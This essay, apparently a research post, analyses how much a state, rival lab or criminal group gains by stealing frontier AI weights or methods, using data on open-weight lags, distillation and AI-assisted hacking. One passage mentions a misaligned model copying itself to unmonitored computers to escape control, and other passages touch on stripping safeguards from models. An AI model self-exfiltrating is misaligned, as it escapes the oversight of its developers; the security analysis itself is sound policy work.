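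The other half of Ord's scenario, a plateau in training, does not describe 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 went through the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by December. An internal model reached 0.225 in November.

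Those three older models also show why the loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5 while the loss hardly changed, and Kaplan attributed such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from trial and error. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a thief gets its benefits with the file. However, some of the benefit comes from reasoning at greater length, and the thief has to supply the computing power for that each time. But OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. On balance, the weights of late 2026 contain much more of a model's ability than Ord assumed in his hundredfold case.

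Even if running costs did grow a hundredfold, the formula would measure only what a thief saves by stealing the model instead of developing it. That comparison makes sense for a company that could have developed the model itself. A state two years behind could not have done so yet, however much it spent, and it might willingly pay the full running cost of a model that finds flaws in its rival's weapons. Ord's argument therefore applies best when the thief has a good alternative to stealing, and much less when a lone leader keeps the model to itself.

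### Weights or secrets?

Kaplan's article also bears on which theft is worth more. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

That is not an enormous amount of computing for a large state or company. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. OpenAI had about 17 times as many at the end of 2025. A thief with 6% of OpenAI's compute could train a model of this size if it knew how.

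If the victim leads mostly because of bigger training runs, its secrets would help a thief with few chips very little, and the thief could get a comparable model only by stealing the finished weights. But if the victim leads mostly because of better methods, the same thief could use those methods to train its own model. Kaplan's account, if correct, makes secrets more valuable relative to weights than many people have assumed. It also means stolen weights go out of date quickly, because better methods soon produce a better model with the same compute.

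Anthropic's conduct suggests that it thinks its know-how would help other developers. It redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might have other motives for keeping evidence private, but this is the reason one would expect if the methods were worth stealing.

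There are three problems with concluding that secrets are simply more worth stealing. The first is that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" Claude models, which may not include the best ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Those are the models a state would most want to reproduce.

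Some methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes an invented technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A thief with few chips would get little from such a secret, though this limit matters less for a state that can manage runs of 10^25 or more.

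Some of the know-how is too long to memorise. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the results. A spy can remember the idea behind one, but the thief would have to copy or rebuild the whole collection.

A thief would also need compute to find new methods. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for making training data and for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on these than on final training runs. Such a company could make a large saving by using stolen secrets to decide which experiments to skip, but it wouldn't learn from them what the victim will discover next year. A state with plenty of chips and poor methods would therefore gain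 most from secrets, while one with few chips would catch up briefly and then fall behind again.

### Copying a fighter aircraft and copying a file

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that it has become much harder for a state to catch up by stealing weapon designs. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships fairly quickly. China's attempt to match American stealth fighters was less successful, despite extensive cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the far greater complexity of modern weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build them is held by experienced engineers and organisations and never appears in a blueprint, so a state that steals the plans for a jet engine may still fail to make blades that survive inside it.

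I think a thief can run the stolen model itself without the victim's know-how. A copied file of weights is identical to the original, and nobody has to manufacture it. An engineer with suitable chips and the right software can load the model and get the same answers the victim gets, without understanding why training produced those particular numbers.

A stolen model does not help the thief build the next one, which depends on the sort of experience that Gilli and Gilli describe, or make chips. Huawei's difficulty in matching Nvidia illustrates their argument, since making advanced processors takes specialised machines and long practice. The model is the only part that is easy to copy, and the thief still has to run it on hardware that is among the hardest things in the world to imitate.

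Military use brings further delays. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compared an organisation that can't assimilate it to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. The paper also gives the example of factories, which at first used electric power as a direct substitute for a central engine. The United States had, by the paper's rough estimate, more than five million AI chips by February 2026, yet AI had not changed the foundations of national power. The paper does not settle whether this was because the models were not capable enough or because people had not yet learned to use them.

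Slow adoption also holds back the victim. If neither side has used the model much, a theft takes away little that the victim currently enjoys.

Pruet and colleagues asked whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make discoveries decisively faster, and they did not claim to know. The answer depends on how capability grows with resources. A thief with a fifth of the victim's compute gets much of the benefit if capability grows gradually, but may get almost none of the benefit that matters if capability jumps at certain thresholds.

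Their example of a jump is military planning. Some plans contain traps that only someone who looks far enough ahead can see. Suppose the victim has enough compute to reliably examine 12 decisions in sequence, and the thief has enough to examine 10. The victim can then set a trap that closes at the eleventh decision, and the thief will walk into it, even though both use the same model. This is theoretical, and real wars may be too unpredictable for such long plans. Weapons matter too. A reader who replied to Greenblatt asked who would win if one side had ten times the compute and a fifth of the drones, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

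### Where the limits bind more

These limits reduce the thief's gain more when one project is far ahead than when many are close together. The leader probably has more compute, better methods and more practice in using its models, while a thief two years behind may never have run a model of that size. If the thief needs eight months to get the copy working, it gains 16 months of progress instead of two years. If it also has only a fifth of the victim's chips, it starts to fall further behind again immediately.

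A close follower in a diffused world can use a stolen model almost immediately because it already has similar chips, software and staff. It might lose two weeks of a gain that was only three months to begin with. The loss is larger when one project leads, so counting only the months between models exaggerates the difference between the two worlds, though 16 months is still much more than two and a half.

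The main exception is a lone leader whose lead comes only from secret methods. A rival state with just as many chips and a capable AI industry could run the stolen model at full scale within weeks. The leader would keep its methods, but it would have no advantage in compute to help it pull away. A diffused world has an exception too, since a group without large data centres faces the same shortage of chips however many companies are at the frontier.

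## What does a theft add when many actors already hold near-frontier models?

A thief whose own model is three months behind the stolen one, and improving as fast as the frontier, will match it in three months anyway. This is the substitution argument. When many actors hold near-frontier models, the thief's best alternative can already do most of what the stolen model can, and will soon do the rest. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, applied the argument to the sale of stolen models. Another state might pay over $100 million for a frontier model, but Banerjee doubted that the weights would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

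How much a thief gains from a stolen model depends on whether the models already available can do the job. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A thief who wanted only to attack those versions would gain nothing from a better model, but one with a target that GLM-5.3 can't breach might gain a great deal from a model only a few months newer.

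### How far behind the alternatives are

The newest figures for general ability come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on a single scale made by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured how many days each open-weight model was behind the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

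Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because a published model doesn't improve until its developer publishes a better one. Progress can also differ greatly between periods of similar length. Kimi was 14 points and 84 days ahead of Ergo, but 31 points and 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. A thief who moved from Kimi to Fable 5.2 would therefore gain about twice as many points as one who moved from Ergo to Kimi, although both would advance by about three months.

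Open models do worse on other measurements of general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of four months since January on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a gap of four to six months on nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months on eight tests with private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to the tests they can see. If so, the open models a thief could use for free are worse than their public scores suggest, and the thief gains more by stealing a model.

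The gap is also wider in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an October comparison on a cybersecurity version of the same index. GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the exact lag is uncertain.

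The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months.

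The leading laboratories' closed models are closer to each other than to the open models. In late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI's four-month average lag corresponded to 8 points, so Google's 3-point gap equals about six weeks. The order also changes quickly. A Google model from early September had scored only 157, and in November Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174.

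We can put these lags into the earlier formula, which subtracts the age of the copy from the thief's lag. For the table, we assume the thief steals a model exactly at the public frontier and needs a month to get it running. The last row repeats the lone-leader case.

| Thief | Lag before the theft | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| A close competitor that wants general ability | 1.5 months | 0.5 |
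| A user of the best open-weight model that wants general ability | 3 months | 2 |
| A user of the best open-weight model that wants hacking ability | 6.5 months | 5.5 |
| A rival of a lone leader | 18 months | 17 |

The table understates the contrast, because a small gain also ends sooner. Suppose that the thief never improves its copy, while its alternative keeps improving at the frontier's pace. A thief who gained two months is two months ahead of its alternative at first, one month ahead after a month, and level after two. Added up over the life of the copy,

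total advantage = (months gained)² / 2

where one unit means being one month ahead for one month. The total is 2 for the thief who gained two months and 144.5 for the thief who gained 17. The lone leader's rival was only six times as far behind before the theft, but it gets about 72 times as much out of the copy. This assumes that every month of lead is worth the same and that the thief doesn't use the copy to build something better.

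### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A company can also narrow the gap without taking anyone's weights if it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation campaigns, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

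According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper. If so, distillation is one reason the gaps above are so small. But the agencies' advisory listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's lists of models.

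Anthropic had made a more specific accusation in a letter to the US Senate's banking committee on 10 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had held about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and called this the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba denied the accusation. On Anthropic's figures, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy ordinary user might have, which helps explain why developers find such campaigns hard to stop.

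Moonshot also disputes that distillation explains its success. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that the company attributes the leap in Kimi K3 to original changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. This is decent evidence that Moonshot has skill of its own. But distillation may still have been important, because a company can train a new architecture on another model's answers, and Moonshot might have collected those answers before the defences improved.

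How much capability distillation transfers depends on the skill and on the size of the model that learns. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that had learned from its outputs. One of these, with 7 billion active parameters (the weights in use for each token) against R1's 37 billion, nearly matched R1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, solving 92.8% to R1's 97.3%. It fell well short on graduate-level science questions, scoring 49.1% to R1's 71.5%. The quantity of data is not much of an obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. If the exchanges that Anthropic described averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would have yielded about 29 billion tokens.

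A distiller gets only the model's answers, not its weights or training methods, and Epoch AI expects a distiller to need its own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. It also misses abilities that the developer's safeguards keep out of the answers, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3 may be an example. The American agencies said that Moonshot had trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and it was 95 days behind the frontier in general ability when its weights were released. But a joint British and American assessment in July found it far behind in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Claude's refusals to help with hacking could account for part of that difference, though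 Moonshot might also have put less effort into the skill.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. An open-weight model can therefore be near the frontier overall but lack the skill a thief wants. The cut does not seem to have removed much of that skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

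Distillation can give a company that wants a good general model much of what it would gain by stealing a publicly accessible one, at far less risk. It can't replace stealing a model that the developer keeps to itself, because the company can't query that model.

### Why steal an unreleased model?

All these gaps are between public models, and Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If so, outsiders are further behind than these gaps show. The added lag is smaller for another leading laboratory, which has internal models too.

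Banerjee wrote a short and, by Banerjee's own account, hasty list of possible motives for stealing weights. Two of its points are reasons not to steal them. A thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to the model, because a large developer can run it more cheaply. The weights alone also reveal little about how to build the next model, except in unusual cases. For example, if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might learn the developer's secrets by questioning the model.

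Most of the other motives weaken when good open-weight models are available. A thief who wants a model without safeguards for surveillance or weapons development could instead download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Activists might steal a model in order to publish it. If open-weight models are three months behind, this would give the public access to that level of capability about three months early, whereas under a lone leader it might be years early. Banerjee also listed the possibility that a misaligned model copies itself to computers its developer can't monitor. Open-weight models don't weaken this motive, because the model would be trying to escape control, and copying itself would help it do that however many equally good models existed.

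The remaining motive for theft is early access to an unreleased model, which Banerjee thought had decent value if the model speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally to do AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold, which would make it far easier to overtake the leader.

The fivefold figure is right only for a thief with no useful AI of its own and enough chips to use the model as the victim does. A thief that already uses AI in its research gains

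speed-up from the theft = stolen model's multiplier / multiplier of the thief's own best model

If the thief's own model has a multiplier of 1.5, stealing GPT-8 makes its research 3.3 times as fast. If the thief's model has a multiplier of 4, the theft speeds up its research by only 25%. A shortage of chips reduces both gains. So the substitution argument can hold for unreleased models only if the thief already has one nearly as good. Scores for general ability are a poor guide to whether it does, as the earlier comparison of Anthropic's Model 2 with Mythos 5 showed.

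### How long did an exclusive capability last?

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but held it back from general release. AISI counted its jump in hacking ability among the largest it had seen since it began testing models in 2023, and said the same of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also released in April. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and GPT-5.5 scored 162. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 171.

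Open-weight developers took longer. GLM-5.3, at 160, was still short of Mythos Preview in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which seems likely for a later model in the same line, people who depend on downloadable models waited about seven months for the hacking ability Anthropic had in April. The gap may have been longer, since Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it.

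OpenAI would therefore have gained very little hacking ability by stealing Mythos Preview in April, while someone who could only download models would have gained about half a year of progress. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. A theft takes away some of that time even when several developers share the lead.

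This is only one case, and the two companies may have been working towards the same jump for months. An ability that depends on a single company's secret method could stay exclusive for much longer.

### When a few months are enough

The substitution argument also assumes that a follower three months behind will need about three months to catch up. But a lag is a measurement of the past. It shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the follower may need more time than the leader did to cover the same ground:

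follower's wait = lag × (leader's research speed over that period / follower's research speed)

If both sides do research at the same speed, a follower three months behind needs three months to reach the leader's present position. But if AI makes the leader's research five times as fast and the follower's only twice as fast, the leader's last three months contain fifteen months of ordinary research, which would take the follower seven and a half months. In that time, a leader that keeps up its speed does more than three years of ordinary research. A theft would therefore save the follower seven and a half months, although the measured lag was only three.

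So far, the measured lags show no sign that the leader is pulling away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also three months. The methods differ, but these estimates would probably have reflected a sharp increase in the leader's advantage. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that AI's help with AI research was at most noticeable and not yet game-changing. It expected this to change within a few years, which could widen the gap between companies with many chips and those with few. If the gap does widen, the measured lag will at first understate how much a theft is worth, because it will still reflect the period before the leader sped up.

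### Theft by a near-equal

Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths, so a theft between two equal laboratories can be worth more than the zero that the arithmetic gives. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on Epoch AI's index in October, but on Artificial Analysis's index Opus 5.5 had 58 and Astra had 53, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A laboratory that held both models could use whichever was better for each task.

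A theft can create a leader among evenly matched laboratories. Suppose that each round of research consists of designing an experiment and then writing the code for it. With its own model, one laboratory takes 10 days for the design and 15 for the code, while another takes 15 days for the design and 10 for the code. Both need 25 days per round, so neither gains on the other. If one steals the other's model, it can use the faster model for each job and finish a round in 20 days. It now works 25% faster than its victim, and after a year it is three months ahead.

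The thief could also train its own model on the stolen model's outputs. The developer could not cut off its access, and only the thief's own chips would limit how many questions it could ask. Developers already try to combine the strengths of different models through ordinary distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that the Chinese companies were trying to extract the best capabilities of each American model. A laboratory can do some of this with any model its competitor sells, so stealing a public model might add little. Stealing an internal model would add more, and taking algorithmic secrets as well would add more still. If each laboratory has a different method that cuts the cost of training by a third, and the two methods work together, the thief can train its next model for about 44% of the original cost, while the victim still pays 67%.

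The gain from combining models could be much smaller in practice than in these examples, because methods often overlap and a model that is better at one job on a test may not be better at it in real use. But a lone leader's rival is unlikely to get this gain, because it is behind at nearly everything and has little of its own to combine with the stolen model. The theft can help it catch up, but to go ahead it needs some other advantage, which a near-equal may already have in its own model.

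## Does the number of leading projects matter when the thief is a criminal or terrorist group?

A criminal or terrorist group wants a model that can do a particular job, such as breaking into a bank's network. It has little reason to care how far behind AI laboratories it is, because it isn't competing with them. If it can't already get a model that does the job, a stolen one may let it carry out an attack it couldn't before, and that attack does the same damage whether one company or ten had such a model.

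### When a theft makes an attack possible

Call the level of ability that an attack requires its capability threshold. For a given group, a theft makes the attack possible only if

best model the group can already use < capability threshold ≤ stolen model

The number of leading projects is not part of this condition, but it can still affect which models the group already has and how many places it could steal from.

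| Who has a model above the threshold | What a theft adds | Places to steal from |
|---|---|---|
| One closed project | The attack becomes possible | 1 |
| Ten closed projects | The attack becomes possible | 10 |
| Ten closed projects and an open-weight developer | Little | The group has no need to steal |

With ten closed projects, the group can choose the one with the weakest security. In the last row, a theft adds little, but only because the group already has the capability without stealing it.

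If the first thief publishes the weights, later thefts add no harm, because everyone else can already download them. If the thief keeps the weights private, a theft by another group adds another attacker. This matters a great deal for extortion, where the damage grows with the number of gangs, but less for an attack that a single group could carry out and that might kill thousands of people.

The group may not have to break into a laboratory itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result to people who could not have removed them themselves. The same could happen with stolen weights. If the laboratories can keep out criminals but not states, as their reported security ratings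 suggest, a gang's best chance of getting a model may be that a more capable thief publishes its copy or loses control of it.

The threshold also differs between groups and changes over time. An experienced hacker may need a model only for the hardest step, while a beginner needs one that can do everything. Better defences raise the threshold for both. Tse and colleagues therefore judge a model's danger partly by how well a society could withstand its misuse, so the same model may be tolerable in one country and too dangerous in another.

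### Marginal risk

This way of counting comes from the debate about whether developers should publish their weights. A policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), used the term "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the brief, defined the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. By this definition, a model that only repeats dangerous facts from Wikipedia has almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

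To estimate the marginal risk of open models, Kapoor and colleagues specify the threat, then establish how much of the harm already happens and how well existing defences limit it. They then assess what open models add and how easily defenders could adapt, and identify the assumptions behind their estimate. Judged against these steps, six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked were incomplete. In their own analysis, they found that open image generators had added considerably to the problem of faked sexual images of real people, while open models that search for software flaws had added little to the existing risk.

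The same steps apply to theft. A thief who publishes the weights turns a closed model into an open one, while a thief who keeps them gives that access only to a single group.

Developers have since used marginal risk in deciding what to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI put more emphasis on it than in earlier releases, because the company could do little to intervene once the weights of its gpt-oss models were public. OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with closed models and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Tse and colleagues propose matching a developer's precautions to how its model compares with the closed frontier, with only light measures for a model well below it. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

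Critics object to the moving baseline. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the models before it, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope and replies to Kapoor and colleagues that an existing risk does not justify accepting a similar one from a new model.

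The objection is a good one against a release policy, because each published model raises the baseline for the next. It is weaker against using marginal risk to measure a theft, which only requires asking what the theft changed. But if a government stops worrying about theft because open-weight models are just as good, it should worry about those models instead.

### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

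Criminals seem to have what they need for ordinary hacking without stealing any weights. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers used software that security testers built to let a model run an attack step by step. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to models.

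*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some of them use older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards CrowdStrike's Eric Loui called easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw.

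In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. They expected this risk to change as models improved, and it did within three years.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports, however, that the NCSC found no new weaknesses in these attacks and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. A stolen frontier model would add little to such an attack, because the group could have carried it out anyway.

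This evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC described current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so a group using a better model more quietly might not appear in its figures. Frontier models may also have passed thresholds that cheap ones haven't. In mid-2026 Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, discussed an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released that January. The evaluation found that the model could compete with the leading closed models on structured hacking tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

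On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the institute had planted no flaw. If no freely downloadable model can do the same, a group that stole one of the two would have an ability it could not get for free until such a model caught up. These open-weight models have recently taken about half a year to catch up in hacking.

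### Would merging the projects keep criminals out?

Governments could merge the leading projects to leave thieves fewer places to steal from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers how this would affect security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help for security. But it would also be a more tempting target, so thieves might try harder and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether the model would be more secure overall.

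Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising is more likely to reduce proliferation to many actors than to reduce the chance that China steals the weights. Stronger security stops the weaker thieves first, and China is one of the most capable. Its rivalry with the United States would also give it an even stronger motive to steal from a single American project. A merger might therefore keep the model away from criminals even if it did not improve the balance between the two states.

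This seems right as far as direct theft goes. But if China stole the model and its copy then leaked, criminals would get it anyway. A merger of Western projects would also leave Chinese developers free to publish their own weights. Hadshar and Davidson first published their note in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, and two years later the best open-weight model is Chinese. A merger can delay criminals only until someone publishes a model good enough for their purpose.

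Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the delay. Z.ai, for instance, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Governments could also require strong security from several separate projects. Hadshar and Davidson thought this might achieve some of what a merger would, without concentrating so much power in one organisation.

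### How much computing does an attack take?

High running costs do little to deter small-scale misuse, the exception that Ord allowed, because a group that needs only a few answers can afford to spend far more on each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model costs half a cent per thousand tokens to run and normally uses 10,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 5 cents. With a hundred times as much computing, an answer costs $5, and the group can produce 200 for $1,000. The same increase would raise the daily bill of a company that serves 100 million answers a day from $5 million to $500 million.

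This extra computing can also bring a weaker model over the threshold. Ord cites estimates that using ten times as much computing per task can improve performance as much as training with three to ten times as much computing, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. So a group might manage with an open-weight model, without stealing anything. If it does steal, it has more models to choose from, because a second-rate company's model may be good enough.

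The exception probably applies better to hacking than to Ord's example, a group that wants information about chemical or biological weapons. Ord notes in the same report that extra computing helps most when someone can check the answer objectively. A hacker can run an attack and see whether it works, but a group with no laboratory has no comparable way to tell a correct answer about biology from a plausible mistake.

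Some cyberattacks using a stolen model clearly take little computing. GLM-5.3 built its working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, and nobody would notice a purchase of that size. Some people doubt that small groups could do much with a stolen model, because they think dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, which is hard to buy in secret. That may well be true of a group that wanted to run thousands of copies for months or build a better model of its own.

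Tse and colleagues take a middle position. They think serving and modifying the largest open-weight models takes enough computing power and expertise to concentrate the risk among well-resourced groups. A criminal gang that makes millions from extortion could be such a group, while a few people planning an attack on a small budget might have to use a smaller model or rent time on someone else's computers.

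### Do many defenders make up for many attackers?

When many projects lead, more companies and governments have models that can find and help repair software flaws. There are signs that this is happening. Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government case study, describes a team that checked its public code with six AI stages, each challenging the one before. A person still reviewed every line of the results.

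Kapoor and colleagues rated the danger from automated searches for flaws as low partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. A theft removes that advantage. If we count from the day defenders get a new model,

exposure = time defenders need to find, fix and install − time until attackers have an equally good model

A negative result counts as zero. The table assumes that a thief has the stolen model running after one month. Without a theft, attackers wait 6.5 months for an open-weight equivalent in the diffused world and 24 months in the concentrated one.

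| Time defenders need | World | Exposure without a theft | Exposure with a theft | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Diffused | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | Concentrated | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 36 months | Diffused | 29.5 months | 35 months | 5.5 months |
| 36 months | Concentrated | 12 months | 35 months | 23 months |

If defenders are quick, a theft does the same damage whether one project leads or many do. If they are slow, a theft adds much more exposure when one project leads, but only because most of that exposure would exist even without a theft when many projects lead.

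The table also depends on the assumption that defenders get the best model immediately in both worlds. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to have less incentive to sell its best AI widely, because it has no competitors. If the project kept that model to itself, most defenders would have no chance to prepare before a thief first used it against them.

Many organisations are slow to repair flaws. According to the NCSC, most of the flaws behind the autumn attacks were ones that organisations should have repaired earlier. More models can find more flaws, but somebody still has to test and install each repair without breaking the system. An attacker whose agent fails, by contrast, can start again. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* similarly argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. In Martin's account of the November warning, the NCSC's David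 Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

Biological defence is even slower. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that new physical defences are often harder, more expensive and more time-consuming than software patches, and suggests setting limits on AI earlier for biological threats than for cyber ones. Ten laboratories with excellent models might design a vaccine sooner than one could, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

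It is less clear that a theft would give a group a biological capability it lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. If a group needed only that kind of knowledge, stealing the closed model would have added almost nothing. But Kapoor and colleagues thought information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack, in which case a high score on such a test is weak evidence of what a group could do. Later models may help with more than information.

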